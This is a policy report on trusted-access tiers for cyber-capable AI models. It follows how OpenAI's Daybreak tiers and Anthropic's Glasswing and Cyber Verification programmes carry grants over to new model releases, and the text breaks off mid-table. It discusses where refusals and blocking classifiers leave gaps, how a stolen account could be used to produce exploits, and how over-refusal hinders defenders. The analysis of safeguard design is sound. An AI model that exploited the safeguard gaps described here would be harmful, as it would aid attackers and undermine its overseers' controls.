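# Keeping trusted-access tiers consistent across successive AI model releases

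## What trusted access is and what changes when a model is replaced

Under trusted access, an AI company gives more capable or less restricted models only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Everyone else gets a generally available model with the standard safeguards. The practice is most developed in computer security, where OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes for people who find and repair software flaws. There are separate programmes for biology laboratories. Most programmes have several tiers, which are named levels of access, each with its own entry requirements and permitted work. A grant is the approval that places a person, organisation or project in a tier.

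Companies replace their models every few months, sometimes sooner, so a grant can last longer than the model it was made for. Carry-over is the rule for whether a grant made for one model applies to its successor. It is more than a clerical matter because a grant depends on the company's judgement of both the person and what that person could do with a particular model. A new model changes the second part of that judgement, even if the person is as trustworthy as before.

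### Why companies look at who is asking

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone planning a break-in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's pilot programme, uses this example to explain why restrictions on harmful requests had also hindered honest work.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) documents the problem with 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Language models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. Defenders can hardly avoid these terms. For example, a student who wants to remove an intruder's persistence mechanism, which lets the intruder keep access to a machine, has to ask how it works. The problem is worse when a model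 works alone through a long task, because it cannot stop to ask what the user meant.

One remedy is to read the request more carefully. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how much the answer would help defence, how often legitimate users ask such things, and how technically complex the task is. This is clearly better than reacting to alarming words. But the method is limited, because the fourth property is an average over everyone who might send the request, and the company has to answer one sender.

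Wybitul (2025) argued in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a safety system with no information about who is asking, or why, will refuse some honest queries and answer some harmful ones. Wybitul proposed reserving dual-use outputs, those that serve both defence and attack, for verified users. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it expanded its programme, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user, the evidence of trustworthiness and the level of access as well as on the model.

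The underlying idea is older than these programmes. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, distinguished giving people an AI system as a file from letting them use it without having a copy. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can control use through the software or through procedure. For instance, to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, the developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and turn away anyone who wanted a diagnosis tool. It could also offer different tiers to different users, monitor their use, and withdraw a capability that later proved unsafe. Shevlane counted the ability to withdraw capabilities as an advantage, but a drawback for users is that the developer can change their access after granting it.

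In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, applied similar thinking to cyber defence under the name "differential access". Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* offers developers three approaches. They can promote access to lower-risk capabilities by spreading them widely among defenders, or manage access to medium-risk ones by controlling distribution and giving certain defenders priority. For the highest-risk capabilities, they can deny access by default and make exceptions for only a select few defenders. The approaches become stricter as capabilities grow, but IAPS wanted developers to favour defenders even under the strictest one. These two commitments conflict when a successor model is more capable, because developers then have a reason to restrict it even though it would be more useful to the defenders they have already approved.

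Two of the proposal's authors, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), returned to it a year later in *Beyond Glasswing*, after Anthropic had given its Mythos model to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. They valued such restricted releases for giving defenders time to repair flaws before attackers acquire the same abilities. They also noted that outsiders find it harder to check a developer's claims about a model they cannot use, and that restricted releases create a sharp divide between those with access and those without.

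### The parts of a grant

A trusted-access grant has six parts, though it looks like a single permission to its holder. A new model release can disrupt all six even if no one edits the tier.

| Part | What it is | What a new release does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified user | The person, organisation or project that passed the checks | The user stays the same, but the checks suited a weaker model |
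| Permitted work | The tasks the tier allows | The wording stays the same and covers more powerful work |
| Model | The system the user may run | New abilities arrive, and the old model eventually goes |
| Refusals | Requests the model itself declines, as a result of its training | New training moves the line |
| Blocking classifier | A separate system that scores requests or outputs for likely misuse and stops those above a threshold | Old settings may no longer fit, or the company may apply different ones |
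| Monitoring | The records and reviews through which the company looks for misuse | The same review has to keep up with faster work |

Requirements differ between companies. For an individual, OpenAI required a paid plan, stricter account security, a physical security key and an identity check, according to its troubleshooting page as of 28 November 2026. Anthropic requires one application per organisation, whose administrators then assign seats, according to the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page. Anthropic also requires data retention for monitoring, with exceptions for some customers who have zero data retention, an arrangement in which the company does not keep prompts and outputs. In the July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic put ransomware development and mass data theft in a class of work that self-service applicants could not unlock.

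Refusals and classifier blocks are easy to confuse because both stop the user's work. A refusal comes from the model's training, so a company that wants fewer refusals will often train another version. A blocking classifier is separate from the model, and the company can relax it for some accounts and not others. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from model-level refusals, in which the model replies but declines to help.

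OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both a block and a refusal in response to a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. The system might block an ordinary GPT-5.5 user with a notice that it had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. Or the model itself might refuse to write the exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and offer a version scanner instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to be more permissive, ran it against the live address.

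OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that help separate the obstruction caused by a model's training from that caused by system-level screening. OpenAI assembled requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the screening on and 2.0% in the Daybreak Blue tier, which removes it. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specially trained version for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. For this class of work, then, nearly all the resistance came from the model's training. Because OpenAI chose difficult requests, the figures do not measure what Blue adds to ordinary code review or malware analysis.

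In the same test, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model in Daybreak Red, completed only 57.3% of the requests. When OpenAI asked for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password store and decrypt a browser's cookies, the older model declined and the newer one complied. A Red customer who switched to the newer model therefore received a much more permissive tool while staying in the same tier.

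Moving to a newer model can also reduce what a tier provides. According to OpenAI's overview page as of 21 November 2026, Blue approval brought "reduced refusals" on GPT-6 Sol but only standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. A Blue user who moved to a newer model therefore kept the approval but lost its benefit. OpenAI has also used "refusals" for both classifier blocks and the model's own behaviour, so a customer cannot tell from the tier's description alone which has changed.

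A new model can let users do more under the same list of permitted tasks. An early tester of GPT-5.6-Cyber, the chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, reported that it took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a testimonial that OpenAI selected, not a measurement. But if the account is even roughly right, permission to do "vulnerability research" now allows much more than it did when the company wrote the list.

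### Four things a company might hold constant

A company that promises approved users consistency could mean at least four things: the same models, the same permitted tasks, the same level of risk, or the same distance from the most capable model. These categories are this report's own, and companies mix them freely.

The simplest way to keep a tier consistent is to hold the models constant. The grant names certain models, and a successor needs a new approval. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5-Cyber this way in November 2026, keeping it for customers who already had access. Anyone can check such a rule against a list of models. But the grant ends when the company retires the models it names, and OpenAI had scheduled GPT-5.5-Cyber for removal from its API on 1 February 2027.

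Security teams are more likely to see access as permission to do certain tasks. They applied because they needed to analyse malware or validate a patch, and they expect to keep doing so when the model is replaced. A company that keeps the permitted tasks the same has to make sure that each new model allows them, which may mean adjusting the classifier, retraining the model, or both.

If the company instead wants the expected harm from a grant to stay level, it has to attach tighter terms to a stronger model. OpenAI endorsed the general principle in April 2026, writing that defences should scale with capability. The standard safeguards for Blue users on GPT-6.1 Sol would fit this approach, although OpenAI gives no reason for them on its overview page.

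The remaining option is to move the grant forward with each release, so that approved users stay equally close to the frontier. Anthropic's tiers, as described on its October 2026 page, cover named models "and new models moving forward". Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, recommended that the US government negotiate agreements covering current and future models, so that priority agencies, contractors and other organisations would keep their access as capabilities advanced. The argument for this option is that attackers get better models over time too. Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about eight months behind the frontier. On that estimate, a defender who stays with one model loses the head start within a year.

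### One security team and one upgrade

A hypothetical team of 20 people looks after a hospital group's software. In spring, an AI company approves them to use Model A, its most capable model at the time. Seventeen of them review code and study malware. The other three write exploits in a closed laboratory to find out which flaws need urgent repair. In autumn, the company releases Model B, which is much better at all of these tasks.

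Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that somebody steals or abuses one of the team's 20 seats, and that the company takes 48 hours to notice and close it. With Model A, the intruder needs 24 hours for each working exploit and can complete two in that time. With Model B, each exploit takes four hours, so the intruder can complete 12. If *p* is the yearly chance of abuse, *t* the hours before the company closes the seat and *h* the hours needed for one exploit, the expected number of harmful exploits a year is *p* × *t* / *h*. Replacing Model A with Model B raises this number from 0.02 to 0.12, making the team's grant six times as dangerous even though the team has done nothing wrong.

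The company has three obvious ways to respond, and each gives up something.

| Decision | Same models | Same tasks | Same risk | Same distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the team on Model A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Move it to Model B with all tasks allowed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Move it to Model B and block most exploit work | No | No | Yes | Only for other work |

A classifier would have to block five in every six exploits to bring the number from twelve back down to two. If it cannot distinguish the intruder from the three specialists, who use the same seats and vocabulary, it will also block five in six of the specialists' legitimate requests. The team applied for trusted access to avoid these false blocks.

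Greater capability causes the conflict. If Model B had been cheaper to run but no faster at writing exploits, the company could have moved the whole team to it without changing the team's tasks, its level of risk or its access to the frontier.

The company could soften the trade-off, but only by reopening the grant. If it closed abused seats within eight hours instead of 48, the intruder would again complete two exploits. Or it could allow exploit work on Model B only for the three people who do it. If abuse is equally likely at every seat, their share of the yearly chance is 0.15%, and the expected number of exploits is 0.018, slightly below where it started. The first change depends on better monitoring. The second depends on knowing who does what on the team, which the company may never have asked when it approved all 20 together. Re-verifying this takes time on both sides with every release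 capable enough to need it.

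## OpenAI's cyber programme from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2

Between February and November 2026, OpenAI moved its approved security users through several model upgrades. At first, these users met fewer obstacles on each new general-purpose model but had to request access again if they wanted a model specially trained for security work. That pattern changed in September, when OpenAI released a general-purpose model whose hacking abilities it placed in its highest risk category.

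### Access levels named after models

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Individuals who passed an automated identity check would meet fewer obstacles on ordinary security tasks. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. The pilot therefore already distinguished between approval that relaxes the safeguards on a model everyone has and approval that gives access to a model others cannot use.

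On 14 April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could examine compiled software for flaws without its source code. Existing members had to give more proof that they were defenders and then request access to the model. OpenAI expected versions of its current safeguards to be enough for the more powerful general-purpose models it was about to release, but it expected specially trained models to need tighter control. If that forecast had held, an ordinary approval could have carried over from one general-purpose model to the next indefinitely.

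The expansion was generous for its time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's approach at the time, which was to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks instead.

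GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for specially approved defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to accept more security requests and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It warned that the new model would not beat GPT-5.5 on every security test.

The programme now had three access levels: GPT-5.5 by default, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Such names go out of date with every release, but customers could tell from them which model each approval covered. By 17 June, OpenAI had made the programme part of Daybreak, its suite of security products. On its help page of that date, OpenAI said that approval did "not automatically" include GPT-5.5-Cyber.

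### Blue, Red and the completion test

On 10 August OpenAI replaced the model names with colours. Daybreak Blue removed the system-level screening from general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red gave access to the specially trained ones, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. The models under each colour can change, so customers now had to look elsewhere to find out what their approval covered.

OpenAI published its completion test of advanced security requests with this launch. The company built the set of requests and ran the test itself. The test measured how often a model responded, not whether its code worked. OpenAI ran each model at the highest publicly available reasoning level and did not say how many requests the set contained.

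| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports the same figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they come from OpenAI's test, so they are not independent confirmation.

Of every 1,000 requests like those in the test, the two Red models, GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, would refuse about 427 and 50 respectively, a difference of 37.7 percentage points. A customer could therefore tell from the "Red" label which kind of work OpenAI had approved, but not how much of it the model would do. A security manager who had written internal rules around the older model's refusals would have had to rewrite them for the newer one.

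OpenAI presented the change as an answer to researchers who had complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. That is a fair reason, since those researchers had passed the checks and still could not do their approved work. But the refusals had also hindered dishonest users who got hold of a Red account, and GPT-5.6-Cyber removed most of the refusals for them too.

Models that refuse less do not always perform better. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. It did worse on a test of finding a flaw in a body of code and writing a good report on it, and OpenAI attributed the weaker result to its shorter reports. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue performed best within the standard 300 turns, though the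 gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. A Red customer would therefore do better with a Blue model for some work, and OpenAI recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

Three days before it introduced Blue and Red, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is the higher of the two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI had rated its earlier cyber-capable models High, the lower of the two.

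A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the test material in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. In that test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it discovered and used two zero-days. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands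 on the computer when the browser opened a web file. These results are strong evidence for OpenAI's conclusion because they include new flaws in real software as well as benchmark scores.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed. Ordinary customers could use Astra with standard safeguards and did not need approval. The rating instead affected how much approved users could do with the model.

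The rating did not by itself determine who got access, though. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development. These rules govern how OpenAI builds and releases a model, but they do not assign customers to tiers. The Next Web had made this criticism of the August launch, writing that the framework "does not govern who gets the keys". OpenAI's plans for Astra are consistent with this. The company intended to start advanced security work with a small group of testers and then extend it through Blue, so it did not consider a Critical model unsuitable for Blue in principle. Some of the test results it reported showed how Astra would perform with Blue access.

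OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. They might slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to security. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company also conceded that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

Blue users waited longer for "reduced refusals" on GPT-6 Astra than the September plan suggested. On its help page as of 21 November, eleven weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI still offered them only to Red customers and wrote that it was working on extending them to Blue. Blue users did not get reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra either, which OpenAI had released by then. They did eventually get them on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI had added later in September, appending their details to the *GPT-6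 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September.

### GPT-6 Cyber and a second gate inside Red

OpenAI released its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. It is built on GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). It was also rated Critical, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber had been rated High. Red approval alone no longer guaranteed access. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) described a release to a limited number of Red customers, with extra identity and account-security requirements, more frequent checks on high-risk requests and more monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

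OpenAI's figures show why it might want a second gate, though the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol overstates the change for Red customers. *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the Linux flaws in OpenAI's test, more than five times the 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same supporting software. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a general-purpose model, and Red customers already had the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber's gain over that model was smaller but still large, with its ExploitGym score about half as high again, at 48.5% against 32.1%.

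OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse, according to the launch announcement that Johnson quoted. Between May and November, the special approval therefore changed from giving access to a more permissive model to giving access to a more capable one.

OpenAI intends to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers, as Bot Mutiny also reported. If it does, the separate approval will have decided only which customers got access first, rather than creating a permanent tier. Given what happened with Astra and Blue, Red customers have some reason not to count on getting access by a particular date.

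### What Blue and Red allowed on 30 November

OpenAI gave the following rules on its help page as of 30 November 2026. "Reduced refusals" is the company's phrase.

| Model | No Daybreak approval | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier supported general-purpose models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
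| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except for some users in Red-approved organisations | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for customers who already had access |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
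| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

A Blue customer can analyse malware with fewer obstacles on GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol, but needs Red to do the same on GPT-6.2 Sol or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI describes Blue work as reviewing code, studying malware, responding to incidents and checking patches. It uses this description for every model, so customers may expect more from Blue on the GPT-6.2 models than they get.

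A model's name does not show what access Blue users have to it. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol look like successive versions of one product, yet each has a different rule for Blue users. The Critical rating may explain the rule for Astra. OpenAI may have kept the later Sol models out of Blue because their abilities had come close to Astra's, but this is a guess, as OpenAI's help page does not give a reason.

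OpenAI added the exception in the third row between 21 and 30 November. It allows "reduced refusals" on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra for a Blue user whose organisation also holds Red approval. If the hospital group in the earlier example held Red approval, its 17 code reviewers could use Astra with fewer refusals while staying in Blue, and only the three exploit writers would need Red. The reviewers would not gain access to the specialised models. The exception does not cover GPT-6.2, so they would need Red as well for that model.

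Under this rule, OpenAI relies partly on its checks on the employer. There is a sensible case for this, because an organisation with Red approval must enforce single sign-on, which lets it control all staff logins centrally, and its administrators decide who gets which tier. But the rule also means that two people with Blue approval, the same skills and the same task can be treated differently because one of them works for a larger customer.

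On 30 November, OpenAI's instructions for administrators were out of date. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, last changed 11 days earlier, still listed Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as keeping standard safeguards with Blue. An administrator in a Red-approved organisation who followed it would have unnecessarily moved reviewers to Red or kept them on an older model.

Individuals lost more than larger customers did. On 10 August, OpenAI had described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations. By 21 November, Red was open only to approved businesses and enterprises. Some individuals held it as an exception, but nobody could apply as an individual. Together with the table, this means that the newest models on which an independent researcher applying at the end of November could get "reduced refusals" were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

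Some of the reasons are practical. OpenAI checks a company's identity as a business, requires single sign-on for Red and, by default, accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses. An organisation can meet these controls more easily than a person can. But in April OpenAI had aimed to serve legitimate defenders "large and small", and it had already found a stricter way to check individuals, by requiring a physical security key. The difference in controls doesn't seem to require closing applications altogether.

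### How far one approval carries

Across products, OpenAI's carry-over rule is simple. An organisation applies once, and approval for the API also covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Across tiers and models, the rules as of 30 November were stricter:

- An approval for Blue does not include Red. OpenAI tells organisations not to assume that they qualify for one because they qualify for the other.
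- An approval for Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber but not GPT-6 Cyber. Turning on Red in an account does not change this.
- Customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber may keep using it until 1 February 2027, when it leaves the API. OpenAI advises them to move to the most capable security model available to them before then.

A customer cannot settle the matter by contract, because OpenAI states that no purchase or commercial agreement guarantees Daybreak access.

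Judging by only two upgrades, OpenAI seems to review customers again when a model's capability rating rises, but not when a model becomes more willing to complete requests. Red customers could move from GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-5.6-Cyber within their tier, even though the share of advanced requests that the model completed rose from 57.3% to 95.0%. They needed a new approval to move to GPT-6 Cyber, which was rated Critical, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High.

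A rule based only on a model's capability rating would leave a gap, because an intruder who takes over a Red account benefits from a more permissive model as well as from a more capable one. If GPT-5.5-Cyber refuses four requests in ten and its successor refuses one in twenty, the intruder can do more with the successor even if the two models are equally capable.

The retirement of GPT-5.5-Cyber also means that, after 1 February 2027, customers who were content with it must either accept a much more permissive model or give up specialised models altogether. For some organisations, keeping GPT-5.5-Cyber might have been the safest choice.

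OpenAI's help page lists no retirement date for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. If OpenAI retired these and the other older models under the rules of 30 November, Blue approval would no longer loosen restrictions on any model for a customer outside a Red-approved organisation. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to add newer models to Blue before withdrawing the old ones.

### Should older models become easier to get?

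A developer can keep a lower tier useful by widening access to older models each time it releases a stronger one. OpenAI might, for example, give Blue users GPT-5.6-Cyber once all Red users have GPT-6 Cyber. Blue users would then keep getting stronger models, but later than Red users.

OpenAI has only partly followed the approach of loosening access to older models as newer ones arrive. When it relaxed restrictions on GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models for some Blue users in late November, GPT-6.2 was already available and still required Red access. This fits the approach, although OpenAI did not give it as the reason. OpenAI instead tightened access to its specialised models. It closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new customers and scheduled it for removal, and never offered it to Blue users.

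The main argument for opening access to older models is that once attackers can download an equally capable open-weight model, restricting the older one mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. OpenAI wrote in February that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026. If open-weight models lag by eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimated, an equivalent would arrive around late December. GPT-5.5-Cyber has much the same abilities, so the case for restricting it would disappear about a month before OpenAI retires it. An open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive around May 2027. These dates are uncertain because the estimate describes models in general, and security skills may spread faster or slower.

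Defenders add that attackers do not wait for approval. "Attackers are already weaponizing frontier models," Manoj Nair of Snyk, a software-security company and partner in the programme, said in May in a statement that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Nair gave no figures, but the complaint does not depend on how common such attacks are, because an application process delays only those who apply, while an attacker can steal an account or run another model. Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

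One reply is that open-weight developers could also limit their models' attack skills, by removing material about cyberattacks from their training data. If all the leading open-weight developers did this, attackers would have to wait longer for an open-weight equivalent of each restricted model.

But the delay might be short. People who hold the weights can try to train the missing skills back in, and attackers need only one capable developer to leave the material in.

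A better objection is that an old model can become more dangerous after its release. OpenAI pointed out in April that better supporting software and more computing time were getting stronger abilities out of existing models. The ExploitBench result is a small example, since GPT-5.6-Cyber came closer to GPT-5.6 Sol with 600 turns than with 300. A company that opens an older model based on its original rating may therefore be relying on an outdated figure, and would need to test the model again with current tools.

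The risk also depends on which model OpenAI opens. Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on the hardest requests by only half a percentage point, so relaxing the screening on an old general-purpose model should add little to the risk from advanced attacks, although it may help attackers with more ordinary ones. Giving Blue users GPT-5.6-Cyber would be a much larger step, because that model completed 95.0% of the same requests. The argument for opening older models is good for general-purpose ones, but for specialised ones it depends on whether attackers already have something comparable. The release of GPT-6 Cyber does not show that they do. OpenAI could find out by running the best open-weight models through ExploitGym and comparing the scores.

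O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argued that restricted access gives large companies a head start, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software that those companies depend on remain exposed to automated searches for flaws. Many of these maintainers work alone and cannot apply for Red. If OpenAI opened an older model to them only after attackers had an open-weight equivalent, they would get no head start. To give them one, OpenAI would have to open the model some months earlier and accept the extra risk of misuse in the meantime.

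## Anthropic's cyber programmes from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Like OpenAI, Anthropic first gave its strongest security model to a small group of defenders and later admitted more. Anthropic customers who move up a tier keep the same models but face fewer blocks, whereas OpenAI customers who move from Blue to Red get specially trained models. When Anthropic merged its two cyber programmes in October 2026, it told members that their tiers would include future models, though it worded the rule for its earliest partners more narrowly.

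### Two programmes side by side

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants could use the model to look for flaws in their own and open-source code, examine compiled programs, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for this work.

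By then Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nolan (2026) reported at the launch that Anthropic worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, noting that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. On that evidence, Anthropic had a good case for checking who could use the model to write exploits, but a weaker one for restricting who could use it to search code for flaws.

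On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to about 200. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It seems to have chosen members mainly by how much damage an attack on them could do, although each one also had to meet its security requirements.

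The second programme, the Cyber Verification Program, was for security professionals whose work triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic had promised it in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement. Applications were free, and the company aimed to answer within two business days, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* as of 17 July 2026. But the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and it had the same access level for malware analysts and penetration testers.

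Anthropic's approval email of 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), shows the terms of a grant at the time. Anthropic lifted its default blocks on "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty" work. Red teaming means imitating a real attacker to test an organisation's defences, and a bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. The grant covered one numbered account and only the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic kept the right to narrow or revoke it.

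The email does not name any model, so the customer had to look elsewhere to find out which models the grant covered. By October the list had grown to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all at the same level.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview, but in June Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 "made the model broadly available while blocking dual-use cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for approved organisations. Anthropic has kept this pairing since. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes them as "the same underlying model".

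A tier therefore changes the safeguards around the model. If an analyst asks Fable 5.2 to take apart a piece of malware, a blocking classifier may stop the request, but it should let the same request through to the same model if the analyst has a grant and uses Mythos 5.2. A higher tier relaxes the classifiers for more kinds of work. As of 2 December, though, Anthropic warned members that the model might still refuse permitted work and that classifiers might still block it.

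This design makes it easier to carry access over from one release to the next. Each new Fable model has a less restricted version, and members can move to it without learning what a differently trained model will and won't do. Anthropic also does not have to train, name and retire a separate security model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The drawback is that much more depends on the classifiers. To misuse Mythos Preview, an outsider first had to get into a member's account. Anyone who pays for Fable already sends requests to the full model, so one classifier miss can be enough to get a harmful answer. On 2 June, a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

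Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the safeguards reduce Fable 5.2's ability at security work, because Anthropic published security scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The security scores do show how much members gained by moving to the new model. On CyScenarioBench, a security benchmark, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%.

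The price has also fallen, from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to a starting price of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. At that starting price, the same budget buys just over three times as many tokens, whether the user is a defender or an intruder using a defender's account.

By October the model names no longer showed which model was better at security work. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, above Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic called it "our most capable cyber model yet" on its October help page. If the company had kept giving Mythos to critical organisations and Opus to other verified teams, the stronger security model would have gone to the group with the quicker checks. That would have been a good reason to merge the programmes, though Anthropic did not give it.

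### Three tiers from October

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the merger on 6 October. The new tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three include the same models but permit different work. The table gives Anthropic's rules as of 2 December 2026.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
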